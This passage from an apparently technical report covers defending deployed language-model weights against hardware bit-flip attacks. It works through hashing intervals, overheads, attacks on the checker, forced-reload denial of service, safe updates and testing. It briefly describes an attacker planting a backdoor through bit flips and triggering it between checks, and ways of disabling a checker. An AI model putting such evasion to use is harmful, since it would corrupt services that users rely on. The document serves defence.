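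It is safer to decide what to protect part by part. High-precision tensors held at most 9.7% of the parameter bits in the six classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues tested, so two more copies would add at most 19.4% to the parameters' memory. The compiled ResNet-50 programs that Chen and colleagues scanned for the BitShield study contain 43 to 57 kilobytes of code, so extra copies take almost no memory. Periodic hashing and a clean copy on disk can then protect the ordinary weights with much less overhead than an ECC.

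The soundest advice is to harden loaders and drivers, which takes developers' time but barely slows the running model. A loader that rejects a damaged file and tries a second copy would turn most of the crashes and lock-ups in Gongye and Fei's experiment into short delays.

### A worked deployment

A company might run the 8-billion-parameter model on one RTX A6000 and answer five requests per second. The card has 48 gigabytes of memory, and the weights occupy 16 of them. It can read 768 gigabytes per second.

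Gan and Ghodsi's figures allow a rough estimate of this card's hashing speed. Their copy of GPT2-XL occupied 8.6 gigabytes. If their longest CPU time of 26 seconds and their greatest speedup of 269 times apply to the same hash function, the GPU hashed the model in about 0.1 seconds, a rate of about 90 gigabytes per second. At that rate, hashing 16 gigabytes would take about 0.18 seconds.

Detection takes longest when a bit flips just after the checker has read it. The flip then goes unnoticed until the next check finishes, so the delay is the checking interval plus 0.18 seconds.

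| Checking interval | Share of memory bandwidth | Share of GPU time | Longest time unnoticed | Answers affected at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.003% | 0.03% | 10 minutes | 3,000 |
| 1 minute | 0.03% | 0.3% | 60.2 seconds | 300 |
| 10 seconds | 0.2% | 1.8% | 10.2 seconds | 51 |
| 1 second | 2.1% | 18% | 1.2 seconds | 6 |

Calculating the hashes takes a much larger share of the card's capacity than reading the weights. A 10-second interval seems reasonable for this service because it takes less than 2% of GPU time. The digests need about 62 megabytes of memory. The company could check small, critical parts more often, such as the normalization weights and the code that runs on the GPU. If these totaled 100 megabytes, checking them every second would take about 0.1% of GPU time.

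Even a short interval between checks does not stop an attacker who needs only one wrong answer, because they could plant a backdoor, send the secret pattern a second later, and get the answer before the next check. The company could hold back each answer until the next check has passed, much as SILK keeps results on the chip. That would add up to 10 seconds to each answer, which may be acceptable for approving payments but not for conversation.

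The KV cache needs separate treatment. If every request begins with the same 10,000 word fragments, vLLM reuses 625 cache blocks of 2.25 MiB, or about 1.5 gigabytes. Copying them to the CPU for checking at every request would move about 7.4 gigabytes per second, almost a quarter of the 32 gigabytes per second that Spoczynski and Melara give as the capacity of a current CPU–GPU connection. Hashing so much data would also strain the CPU. Hashing the blocks on the GPU would avoid the copying and take about 8% of the GPU's time. Yamamoto and Matsuura suggest it would also shorten the gap between checking the data and using it.

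### Attacks on the checker

Flipping a bit in a stored digest only causes a false alarm, because the digest no longer matches the correct weights. To hide a changed weight, an attacker would have to flip about 128 of the digest's 256 bits so that it matches the new weights. Attacking the checker's code is easier, because one flip may be enough to skip the comparison.

BitShield deals with this by making its calculations depend on the code's checksum. Another option is to run part of the checker on a separate machine. At each check, that machine sends the GPU a new random number, and the GPU must return a digest of the weights combined with that number. The machine compares this digest with one it calculates from its own clean copy of the weights. A GPU program cannot produce the right digest by skipping the calculation or repeating an old digest.

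The operator can also test the alarm by changing a block of memory that the model does not use. If no alarm follows within one interval, the checker is broken. This test adds almost no overhead, but it would not detect an attacker who had disabled only one layer's check.

An attacker who controls the host can defeat most software checks. *GPUBreach* also describes stealthy changes to GPU code, and a checker that runs on the GPU would be exposed to them. Only hardware that holds its own keys and is outside the host's control, the kind SILK assumes, can still check the model.

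### Forced reloads

A detector gives attackers a new way to interrupt the service, because they can cause harmless flips just to set off the alarm. Gongye and Fei raise this objection to checksums. If the company in the example reloads all 16 gigabytes from a disk that reads 3 gigabytes per second, each reload takes about 5 seconds. An attacker who sets off an alarm after every 20 seconds of normal operation keeps the service down for a fifth of the time.

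Replacing only the damaged block greatly reduces this harm. With a separate digest for each 8,192-byte block, the checker can identify the damaged block and replace it almost at once with a clean copy from the host's memory. The operator should then stop using that part of the GPU's memory, or the attacker could flip the same cell again. Repeated alarms are also a reason to move other customers' programs off the card, since one of them may be causing the flips.

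Some defences make it easier for an attacker to interrupt service. SILK locks a key after 64 failed checks so that attackers cannot keep guessing. An attacker who gets one flip past ECC every 20 seconds could lock the key in about 21 minutes, if each flip causes one failed check. Qi and colleagues exclude such denial-of-service attacks from the threats they consider.

### Weights that change legitimately

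Companies regularly retrain models or replace parts of them, and a checker must not mistake an update for an attack. The publisher can sign each new version together with a version number. The loader accepts a version only if its signature is valid and its number is at least as high as that of the last version accepted, so an attacker cannot bring back an old version with a known weakness.

With a Merkle tree, a program can update one block without hashing the whole model again. The 16-gigabyte model has about two million blocks, so there are about 21 levels between a block and the root. If one block changes, the program has to calculate only about 21 new digests above it.

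Gan and Ghodsi also use lattice hashing, which adds the blocks' digests together. Suppose a toy version keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 16. The digests 5, 9 and 14 add up to 28, which leaves 12. If an update changes the second digest from 9 to 3, the program subtracts 9 from 12 and adds 3 to get 6. Adding all three digests again gives the same result, since 22 also leaves 6. Real digests are far longer, and they include each block's position, so swapping two blocks changes the total.

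Many companies adapt a model by adding a small set of weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Spoczynski and Melara point out that a check then has to cover the base model, the adapter and the link between them. Otherwise an attacker could combine two genuine files that do not belong together.

Training is harder to protect because it changes nearly all the weights at every step, which invalidates any fixed digest of them. Authentication codes that the hardware updates with every write would still work, and so would checksums inside the matrix multiplications.

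### What any software needs and what only models need

Most of these measures would help any program. Databases and login tools also need signed files, careful loaders, ECC memory, protected page tables and unmodified code. *GPUBreach* calls for designers to reconsider how far the GPU driver should trust the GPU. The driver has full rights on the host, so a more secure one would protect every program on the machine.

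Other measures are specific to models, such as keeping extra copies of a quantized network's scaling factors and rebuilding a language model's KV cache from its weights. Tolerating errors that do not change the final answer also makes sense mainly for neural networks, but checksums in matrix multiplication suit scientific programs too.

Models are easier to protect than many conventional programs in one respect, because nearly all of a model's memory stays the same between updates and the operator can hash it in the background. A busy database would need a new digest after every write. A model's size means that hashing takes more computation, but the overhead appears manageable in the worked example.

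### How to test a scheme

A test should cover every row of the coverage table at each of the moments listed for it. For small parts, such as headers, code and scaling factors, testers can flip every bit, as Gongye and Fei did with their whole file. For large arrays of weights, they have to sample the bits and add those that known attacks would choose. They should also flip bits in the checker and its digests, and try two and three flips in the same ECC block.

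For each flip, the testers should record whether the scheme detected it, how long that took, how many wrong answers the service had already sent and whether it recovered without help. Yamamoto and Matsuura caught all 120 flips, but with so few trials the true share of missed flips could still be as high as 2.5%. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a checker misses fewer than one flip in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a miss.

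Chen and colleagues report that BitShield stops 97.51% of attacks. If attempts succeed independently at the remaining rate of 2.49%, an attacker who can make 28 of them has about a 50% chance of at least one success. The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on what the operator does after the first alarm, so the test should include the operator's response. Results for each part matter more than an overall rate, because an average can hide a weak part and the attacker will choose the least protected one.

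Finally, testers should measure the overhead on a server handling many simultaneous requests, where the checks compete with the model for memory bandwidth. They should also run the scheme for weeks without injecting any flips to count false alarms, because an operator who receives them often may switch the scheme off.
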